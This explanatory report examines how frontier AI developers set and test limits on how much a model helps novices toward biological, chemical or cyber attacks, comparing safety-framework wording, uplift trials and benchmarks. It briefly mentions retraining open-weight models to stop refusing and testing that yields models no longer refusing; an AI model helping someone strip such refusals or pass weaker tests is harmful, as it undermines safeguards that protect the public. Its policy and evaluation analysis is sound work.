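# How much may AI lower the barriers to an attack? Turning dual-use capability evaluations into usable risk limits

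## What does "how much lowering of barriers is too much?" ask?

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. For example, a model that can explain why a cell culture died is useful to a hospital laboratory and could also help someone trying to grow a pathogen. Developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that specify which capabilities trigger stronger safeguards or a halt to development or release. For each new model, a developer has to decide whether the test results put the model over a limit in the framework.

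In a hypothetical trial, a developer gives the same laboratory task to two groups of people with little training in biology. The success rate is 20% in the group that has only internet search and 50% in the group that also has the model. The developer has promised not to release a model that gives novices "significant" help towards a biological weapon. One reader could argue that this model is over the limit because the success rate more than doubled. Another could reply that half the participants with the model still failed, and that the trial tested only one of the many tasks an attack requires. The data can't settle their disagreement because the developer's framework has no figure for how much help is significant.

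### Where the question comes from

In May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the time of a summit in Seoul. Under the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies are to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they arrived at them, and give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. They are not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep it below the threshold.

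Under the commitments, companies may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors such as the safeguards in place, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A limit defined only by the word "significant" does not obviously meet that requirement.

In a working paper of 15 November 2024, five researchers at the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (Barrett, Newman, Raman, Madkour and Murphy) asked how far a model may lower the barriers to an attack before the risk becomes intolerable, and proposed some numerical limits. The draft covered capabilities that could be used maliciously. After a workshop that December, the group widened the scope to include harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and published the result as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial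 Intelligence*. The narrower scope is enough for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where an intolerable risk is one that should stop development or release unless it is adequately mitigated.

The problem is hard to avoid because, as Raman and colleagues write, capability evaluations implicitly encode a tolerance for risk and do not necessarily replace estimates of risk. A developer who decides that a 50% success rate is acceptable has also taken a position on how much danger is acceptable, even if no one wrote it down.

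At the time, this was partly preparation. But by June 2025, the Berkeley group wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that models had started to approach the established thresholds.

### How developers test for dangerous help

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Developers run it on the model alone, with no human participants, so a score of 80% does not directly show what a novice could do with the answers.

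In a red-team exercise people, often domain experts, try to get dangerous help from the model, and the developer or outside experts rate what they obtain. Such an exercise can go into sensitive details and is more accurate for it, according to Raman and colleagues, but it also costs more. They therefore repeat an earlier recommendation to start with benchmarks and reserve in-depth red-teaming for models whose scores indicate high dual-use potential. The method has another limit besides cost. An expert who extracts a dangerous answer has proved that the model can produce one. As Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, that alone is no stable basis for concluding that the model systematically helps non-experts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

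An uplift trial addresses that gap by comparing people who have the model with a control group who do not. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it; in the invented case it is 30 percentage points. If the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, they can attribute the difference to the model rather than to, for example, more motivated participants in one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways this can still go wrong, such as members of the control group secretly using an AI model or the developer updating the model partway through the study.

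According to the same guidelines, organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has reserved "uplift studies" for research on how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI has occasionally used "uplift" for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants. Two developers who both report "low uplift" may therefore have measured different things.

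None of these methods is enough on its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises developers to use several evaluations together. But its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

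Developers and regulators have used or proposed several kinds of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the trade-offs of each.

A compute threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, is a set amount of computing power used in training. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model crosses it, but the threshold is only loosely related to harm. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and some large models have only benign capabilities. The Forum considers the threshold useful at best as a first filter.

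A capability threshold is a limit stated as something a model can do or help someone do. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) summarises a current example, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model with tools reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human involvement, or plan and run a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. This wording is relatively concrete, but it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI first placed a model at this level in September 2026, and has since released another, GPT-6.1 Terra, with the protections it built for the first. A model over a capability threshold can therefore still reach the public if the developer judges the safeguards adequate.

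A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can compare with long records of failures. AI developers have no such records, so to compare an AI model with a risk threshold they need a risk model, a calculation that breaks an attack into steps and estimates the probability and damage of the whole. Where data is missing, they may use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists or forecasters.

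The same capability result can correspond to very different levels of risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack over a decade, and 1% of those that complete the tested step also complete everything else. Raising success at the tested step from 20% to 50% then raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.02 to 0.05. If a thousand groups make the attempt, the same uplift raises it from 2 to 5.

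The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which start from a harmful outcome and test whether the model could enable a scenario that leads to it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve published policies, shows that most developers have chosen capability thresholds instead. They chose them because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than computing power is. The types can be used together. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, participants generally agreed that there should be different types of threshold for different purposes and that multiple stakeholders should set them.

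### What a usable limit must specify

A developer can apply a capability threshold to a trial result only if its wording fixes five things:

1. who is helped;
2. at what task;
3. compared with what;
4. by how much;
5. with what certainty.

Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, give a similar list for designing uplift studies: the actor population, the information available without the model, the scope of the attack, the scoring criteria and the decision rule. Words like "significant" cause trouble mostly because one or more of these is left unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' frameworks, found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

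A model may help one group a good deal and another hardly at all, so it matters who is being helped. Even "novice" can mean a person who left school at sixteen or a second-year biology student. For their biological trials, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science and at most an unfinished degree in the field, or equivalent experience. The Frontier Model Forum reports full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled actors, although several developers also track help to people with doctorates, who might attempt something worse. Where the model does the work itself, as in OpenAI's Critical level, the person may need to supply little more than a goal.

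The question needs to specify a task, because a trial can test one laboratory procedure, a written plan, or a chain of steps from buying materials to release, and success at one does not imply success at another. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory or to dangerous materials. Nobody can ethically test the whole chain. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants wrote plans and experts estimated how likely the plans were to succeed. Whoever sets a limit should therefore name the task that stands in for the attack and give some reason to think it is a fair substitute.

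Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond a baseline. The baseline is whatever the developer compares the model's help with, such as internet search alone or older AI models, so changing it changes the marginal risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose novices succeed 20% of the time with search alone, 30% with last year's model, 40% with this year's and 50% with next year's. Each model adds only 10 percentage points to the previous success rate. A developer who always compares with the latest rival model could call every increase minor, even though novices would end up succeeding two and a half times as often as with search alone.

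Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and object to it most strongly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can effectively withdraw. One remedy is to fix the baseline at the resources available in a given year. The Frontier Model Forum sees merit in this but warns that a fixed year may be too inflexible as the wider level of risk changes. Many thresholds leave the choice of baseline open. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, their language often doesn't specify whether the human baseline is itself AI-assisted.

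The frameworks are vaguest about **how much** of an increase is too much. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the words "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to exercise judgement, which makes it difficult to compare companies. A number alone would not fix this, because it needs a unit. A rise from 20% to 50% is 30 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. A rise from 2% to 5% is also a factor of 2.5, but only 3 points. Gupta and colleagues count an increase as material if it is at least 10% of the range of the measure and is statistically significant, both for plans that people write from scratch and for plans they revise with the model's help. On a scale from 0 to 100% that means 10 points, which the invented case easily exceeds. Raman and colleagues define a "substantial" increase as "something greater than detectable", which is hard to use as a limit on its own because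 what a trial can detect depends on how many people take part.

Part of the question is how certain a developer must be that the uplift is below the limit. Suppose the framework did set a limit, at an uplift of 40 percentage points, and the trial found 30. With 10 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) runs from about −10 to +70 points. With 100 in each group it runs from 17 to 43, and with 400 from 24 to 36. Raman and colleagues describe two rules a developer might adopt. The first requires the average uplift to be below the limit, and the result passes at all three sample sizes. The second requires the upper end of the interval to be below the limit, and the result passes only with 400 people in each group. They recommend further work with a larger sample when the interval overlaps the limit.

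The stricter rule comes closer to ruling out, which means showing with enough confidence that a model is below a threshold. Failing to find a statistically significant effect is much weaker evidence. The trial with 10 people per group finds no significant effect, yet its data are compatible with a very large uplift. So if a developer treats "not significant" as "safe", a more demanding standard of proof lets more models through, even though it is more careful as science. Gupta and colleagues test at the 5% level, with a correction for multiple comparisons, while *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for new causal claims. With 30 people per group, a single comparison of 20% with 50% is significant at the 5% level but not at 0.5%.

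Some researchers doubt that trials should produce verdicts of this kind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on the development of a laboratory protocol, argues that rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful than formal hypothesis tests, partly because regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision. The preference for description is reasonable in a young field with small samples. But companies that signed the Seoul commitments have promised to assess whether a threshold has been breached, so their decision is closer to go/no-go than the paper suggests.

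In the invented case, a complete limit might apply to people with at most an unfinished biology degree. Their success rate at the named laboratory task when using the model may be no more than 40 percentage points higher than that of a similar group with internet search alone, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference must be below 40 points. If the developer thinks real danger begins at 50 points, acting at 40 leaves a deliberate 10-point margin of safety. The model would pass on the results of the trial with 400 people per group, but after the trial with 100, the developer would need to recruit more participants. Neither trial could show that 40 points is the right limit because, as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* points out, capability tests do not measure how much the overall risk of an attack would rise.

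## What limits do developers' safety frameworks state?

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies three of the five things a usable limit needs: who is helped, at what task and compared with what. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI counts assistance as counterfactual if it goes beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would provide. The threshold includes no figure for "meaningful" and no rule on how certain the testers must be.

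OpenAI may still deploy a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The level above, Critical, covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers a model that can produce a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it specifies safeguards strong enough for that level.

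### The thresholds side by side

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum collected the biological thresholds of six companies and found that they varied only slightly. Broadly, a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other available resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat.

The table divides the wording of each threshold into the five things. Rows marked "2025" show the wording in force in May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which now has separate thresholds for non-novel (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons.

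| Threshold | Who is helped? | At what task? | Compared with what? | By how much? | With what certainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or producing a regulated or novel one from start to finish | Not stated | Enough to "enable" the expert, or to need no human | Not stated |
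| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | People with basic STEM backgrounds, funding and up to a year | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Developing CBRN weapons | Not stated | "Substantially" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A "low-resourced actor" | Dual-use scientific protocols, with a resulting increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated | "Significantly", for a "substantial" increase | Not stated |
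| Meta (2025) | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex chemical and biological workflows, including laboratory protocols | Not stated | Enough to "succeed", and to do so "consistently" | Not stated |
| Microsoft, High (2025) | Someone with a relevant PhD, or with a medium level of skill | Developing and delivering a novel CBRN threat (PhD) or a known one (medium skill) | Not stated | "Meaningful" | Not stated |
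| Amazon (2025) | Someone who is not a subject expert | Producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material", enough to do so "reliably" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Not stated | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not stated | "Removes existing bottlenecks" | Not stated |
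| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | Exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or running novel attacks on hardened targets | Not stated | "Many" systems, flaws of "all severity levels" | Not stated |

The certainty column is empty in every row. Amazon's "reliably" and Meta's "consistently" describe how often the attacker must succeed. Neither word specifies how many participants a trial needs or whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass.

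The companies appear to agree most about who is helped, but OpenAI's "novice" overlaps with Microsoft's "medium skill". OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background, and Microsoft's example of medium skill is an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), so the same chemistry graduate could fit both labels. Microsoft also has a low-skilled category, and a model that significantly lowers the barriers for that group reaches Microsoft's top level, Critical. OpenAI puts help for novices with known weapons under its High level, however large the help is.

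The choice between "and" and "or" in the task column also affects which models cross a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 wording covered help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, so on a literal reading help with one stage was enough. Amazon's covered producing *and* deploying. A model that helped greatly with laboratory work but not with any later stage would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. Meta's wording is closest to something researchers can test directly, because it refers to laboratory workflows and protocols.

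General rules elsewhere in the frameworks fill some gaps in the baseline column. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft compared a model with currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model made possible a "net new" outcome, meaning one that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. These baselines change as technology advances, while OpenAI's is fixed at 2021 and Anthropic's at 2023.

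OpenAI uses 2021 as a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has High capability, but when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first assess that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy also measured capability against a fixed point and had a similar clause.

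### Cyber thresholds

The first column is nearly empty for OpenAI's two cyber thresholds, with good reason in the case of Critical, because the model does the work itself. Most biological thresholds concern what a person can achieve with a model's help. Testing the model alone therefore gives more direct evidence about the cyber thresholds than about the biological ones, where someone still has to carry out the procedure.

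The High threshold does not fully define the target. It refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, so an evaluator must decide whether a practice network with no defenders on duty is reasonably hardened. OpenAI says who would benefit in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The middle tier of that framework applies to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" and otherwise repeats the High wording.

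The Frontier Model Forum says that cyber evaluations across the industry usually check whether a model could either enable new attacks that get past current defences or dramatically reduce the expertise that a sophisticated operation requires. The word "dramatically" sets the threshold here, as "significantly" does in biology.

### What "meaningful" and "significant" mean

None of the thresholds in the table defines its key word with a number, and the general definitions help little. OpenAI describes a capability threshold as something that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm", and High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors", so "meaningfully" is explained only by "significantly". Anthropic's CBRN-4 similarly gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one example of substantial uplift. The statistical sense of "significant" does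 not help either, because it concerns whether an effect exists, not how large it is.

OpenAI's verb "enables" is a better clue. Read strictly, it means that people can do something with the model that they could not do without it. In the invented trial, the model on balance enabled 30 people in every 100 in this sense. But the threshold refers to "novice actors" in general and does not specify whether enabling 30 in 100, or even 3 in 100, is enough.

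The examples in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* come closest to a definition. The middle biological tier covers information that resembles a direct conversation with a subject expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals, and that leads to successful troubleshooting. The lowest tier already includes a model that troubleshoots common failures unprompted and gives detailed step-by-step guidance. The boundary between the two tiers therefore lies somewhere between competent and expert help, and an experienced biologist could probably recognise it.

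However, these examples mostly describe the quality of the information, while the threshold is about what novices can do with it. Experts might rate a model's answers as equal to a specialist's, while a trial might find that novices using the model did no better than the control group. The ratings would point to the middle tier, but the trial would suggest that the model had not enabled anyone. OpenAI does not specify in its text which kind of evidence takes priority.

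In another reading, the Frontier Model Forum describes dangerous help as specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or instruction that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker would traditionally need. Savings in expertise, resources and time are measurable in principle, for example in months of training or dollars. The Forum does not suggest an amount for any of them, although it thinks a consensus on "significant" uplift may be useful.

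### The numbers that frameworks do contain

OpenAI has two numerical definitions of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The second threshold is at least 20 times lower for deaths and at least 100 times lower for losses.

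The biological thresholds in the two documents nevertheless have almost the same wording. If OpenAI had derived the tolerable amount of help from the harm it wanted to prevent, the lower harm figure should have produced a stricter limit. It seems more likely that OpenAI uses the harm figures to decide which dangers belong in the framework, and chose the capability wording separately. OpenAI describes its biological tiers as a system that "quantifies" capabilities, but the only number in the tier descriptions is the year 2021.

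Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written numerical thresholds for a different danger, the automation of AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain this for several months. Anthropic's threshold was AI that would compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

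Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy shows that readers could take this number to mean either a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in April 2026, specified the first meaning. So developers are willing to put numbers on capabilities, but they still need to state exactly what each number measures.

OpenAI also uses numbers that do not appear in its published table of capability thresholds. Before testing, it sets "indicative thresholds", levels of performance on automated tests at which a model may have reached High or Critical. If a model scores below these levels, the company's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it is not High or Critical. A higher score calls for more evidence and what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". OpenAI says in the later document that passing some tests does not establish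 that a model has reached a threshold.

### Why a refusal rate is not a capability limit

A developer could set a precise limit on how often its model answers dangerous requests. For example, it could promise to release a model only if the model answers fewer than 5% of a fixed set of prohibited questions. Anyone with the questions and the model could check such a limit.

The 5% limit measures the safeguard, not how much the model knows. Suppose one model knows a great deal about pathogens and refuses 99% of dangerous requests, while another knows almost nothing and refuses none. The first passes the limit and the second fails, although the first is much more useful to an attacker who gets around the refusals. If the developer releases the model's weights, users can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

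OpenAI measures a model's dangerous capabilities separately from its refusals. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and equips it with the best available tools. It presents refusals later, in a separate report on safeguards, as evidence that malicious users cannot reach the capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum makes the same division in general terms. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An "acceptable deployment threshold" tests whether a model with that ability is safe enough to release once the safeguards are in place. A refusal rate can inform the deployment judgement but can't replace the capability judgement. Neither judgement is numerical. For deployment, the companies require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk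 (OpenAI), "effectively reduce" the harm (Microsoft) or "appropriately mitigate" it (Amazon).

### The case for leaving the numbers out

The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers cannot yet estimate risk well enough to set limits on it. They lack the accident records that aviation has, their models may fail in new ways, and the interaction between a model and society is hard to calculate. In its later report, the Forum adds that the threat is often a person trying to cause harm, whereas aviation rules mostly deal with unintended failure. It also notes that when developers do have numbers for risk, these often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data. A capability threshold stated in words lets a company act before anyone has solved these problems.

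A single figure also could not cover all threats, because an amateur who copies a known weapon needs different help from a state laboratory that designs a new one. The Forum presents regular revision as the way to deal with this uncertainty, since companies can add or amend risks as their understanding improves.

Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. An early version of its policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin intended to give warning before further training made a model dangerous. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, and that it could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques. It relied on rough predictions instead and changed the policy. It also found that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's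 abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A fixed score is of little use as a risk limit if results depend so heavily on the testers' effort.

Because of this dependence, a company under pressure to release a model could meet a published cut-off by testing less thoroughly, a further problem that the Forum's papers do not raise. Qualitative wording hardly prevents this, since a company that wants a favourable result can also test less thoroughly and then declare the help not "significant".

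Developers also wrote some thresholds for hypothetical models that real models may now meet. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to revise the text before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical cyber threshold and announced that the framework would change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated from 2023.

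OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. The reviews add stages at which someone must make a judgement, but that judgement is still qualitative.

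Anthropic has revised its policy even more often, listing eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them within about three months in 2026. The last version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this revision among the changes since the previous report. Such revisions may improve a threshold, but they also mean that an outsider has to check which wording applied when the company assessed a particular model.

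### The critics' reply

Critics object that a vague threshold, such as "meaningful" assistance, lets the company that wants to release a model decide whether the model has crossed it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evaluation results and recommends what to do. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

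*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it treats the level of assurance. The post also notes that the framework contains little about the evaluations themselves, which readers have to look for in each model's accompanying reports. The empty last column of the table supports this. A company could apply a lenient standard of proof to one model and a strict one to the next without violating any published threshold.

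OpenAI also cut the number of risk levels, from four in its first framework (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to two in its second (High and Critical). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower two levels triggered little, since every decent model would reach Medium anyway, but argues that they helped people compare models and think about how close a model was to danger. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has since brought back one lower tier.

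The Forum partly agrees with the critics. It concedes that "significant" is a subjective term. It also argues, in its paper on thresholds, that companies should set limits in advance because decisions otherwise become ad hoc and nobody is accountable for them. Setting a limit in advance helps less if its main term is defined only when the results arrive.

The Forum's strongest argument, that accident records are missing, rules out only some kinds of limit. Without those records, a company can't promise to keep the probability of a mass-casualty attack below, say, one in a million. It can still promise to treat an improvement of 20 percentage points on a named laboratory task as significant, because that doesn't require estimating how many attacks will happen. The choice of 20 would be partly arbitrary, and the company might have to change it as tests improved. But outsiders could see the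 change and ask for the reason, whereas a company can change what it means by "significant" without changing the text of its framework.

Outside review could compensate for some of the vagueness by giving someone outside the company's management a say in whether the evidence is convincing. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, to request external review of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers would still need to know how much help Anthropic considers significant to decide whether a model provides that much.

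## What have red-team exercises and uplift trials measured?

Only a handful of studies could inform a numerical definition of "significant" help with a biological weapon. In some, participants planned an attack on paper. In others, they answered test questions or solved problems at a computer, and in one large trial they worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The results seem to conflict. Novices answered biology questions several times more accurately with AI models than with internet search alone, but in the laboratory, those with AI models completed the core tasks no more often.

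Participants can write a plan that covers every stage of an attack, but they don't carry it out. In laboratory studies, participants do real work on tasks that stand in for only a few of those stages.

### Attack-planning exercises

Gupta and colleagues, surveying earlier work, describe a 2023 classroom exercise without a control group in which chatbots gave dual-use information to people with no scientific training. In a later controlled exercise at RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect. The models also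 dated from the summer of 2023.

A larger study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, followed in January 2024. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. They worked on tasks from five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. OpenAI randomly assigned some members of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet.

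On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and even the largest falls just short of the 10% of the scale that Gupta and colleagues require before they call an increase material.

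OpenAI did not treat the result as proof of safety. It warned that statistical significance is a limited measure of a model's risk, and that more research was needed on what level of performance would indicate a meaningful increase in risk.

By contrast, Anthropic's internal trials in 2025 found that models notably helped novices working on acquiring a biological weapon, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, some with only eight to ten participants. In a group that small, two or three unusually able people can change the average a lot.

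In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published one of the largest planning studies so far. It tested a frontier model before its release and had 527 participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. In the biological part, 45 people wrote a plan with internet search only, 49 had the model from the start, and another 45 wrote a plan with internet search and revised it with the model the next day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

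In biology, the researchers found no material uplift. The experts put the average chance that a model-assisted plan would lead to a successful release at 7%, and the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% (both figures are the lower of two panels' averages). Yet they also rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than a specialist's in 19% of the biological cases, almost twice the researchers' limit of 10%. This is an example of the conflict that OpenAI's framework leaves unresolved, where a model gives expert-level answers but novices gain little from it.

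"No material uplift" is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because the researchers counted an improvement only if it met all their conditions for both new and revised plans. In chemistry, the model improved operational aspects of revised plans, such as avoiding detection, but this did not meet all the conditions. A modest benefit in biology could have gone unconfirmed for the same reason.

Only the radiological plans met the full test. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help involved and updated its content filter. When the researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded their limits.

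### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has become a standard benchmark for practical knowledge of viruses. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote its 322 questions about how to diagnose and fix problems in experiments. About three dozen leading experts answered portions of the test and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists.

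The experts' score is low partly because they get credit for a question only if they pick out all the correct statements, and no incorrect ones, from a list of four to ten. Someone who judges nine of ten statements correctly gets no credit, and guessing is nearly useless because ten statements allow 1,024 different answers. The scores are good for ranking models and people against each other, but a score of 22% does not mean that experts fail to solve 78% of their laboratory problems.

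Two developers can also report scores under the same benchmark name after testing different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the full benchmark has 279 questions but excludes the 172 that need images, so its score covers only 107. Laboratory workers need visual skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, that a text-only score doesn't measure.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers. It found that the most common kind, publicly described benchmarks, had all saturated quickly, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Even benchmarks designed around practical laboratory skills left out many complications of real work.

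Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND reached a less gloomy conclusion in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026). They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Many tasks no longer provided useful information, but a set of hard ones still separated the models, and recent progress was concentrated on those tasks. Experts think these hard tasks are relevant to real-world risk, although the scores cannot confirm it.

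The review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. The gap matters more now that scores have risen. As long as models did worse than experts, a developer could use a benchmark to help rule out danger. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument no longer works for most biology benchmarks. But a high score does not establish that a novice with the model could do what an expert can.

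### Novices with AI models at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested that with people instead of models alone. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy took the written tests over two months, alternating between internet search alone and internet search plus AI models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer computer task each, using internet search either alone or with the AI models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants could consult several and compare the answers.

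Across the eight benchmarks, the researchers report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, that interval is for an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. They estimate that accuracy, after adjustment, rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four and the success rate by about three and a half.

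The average also conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task | Average score with internet only | Average score with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, one programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
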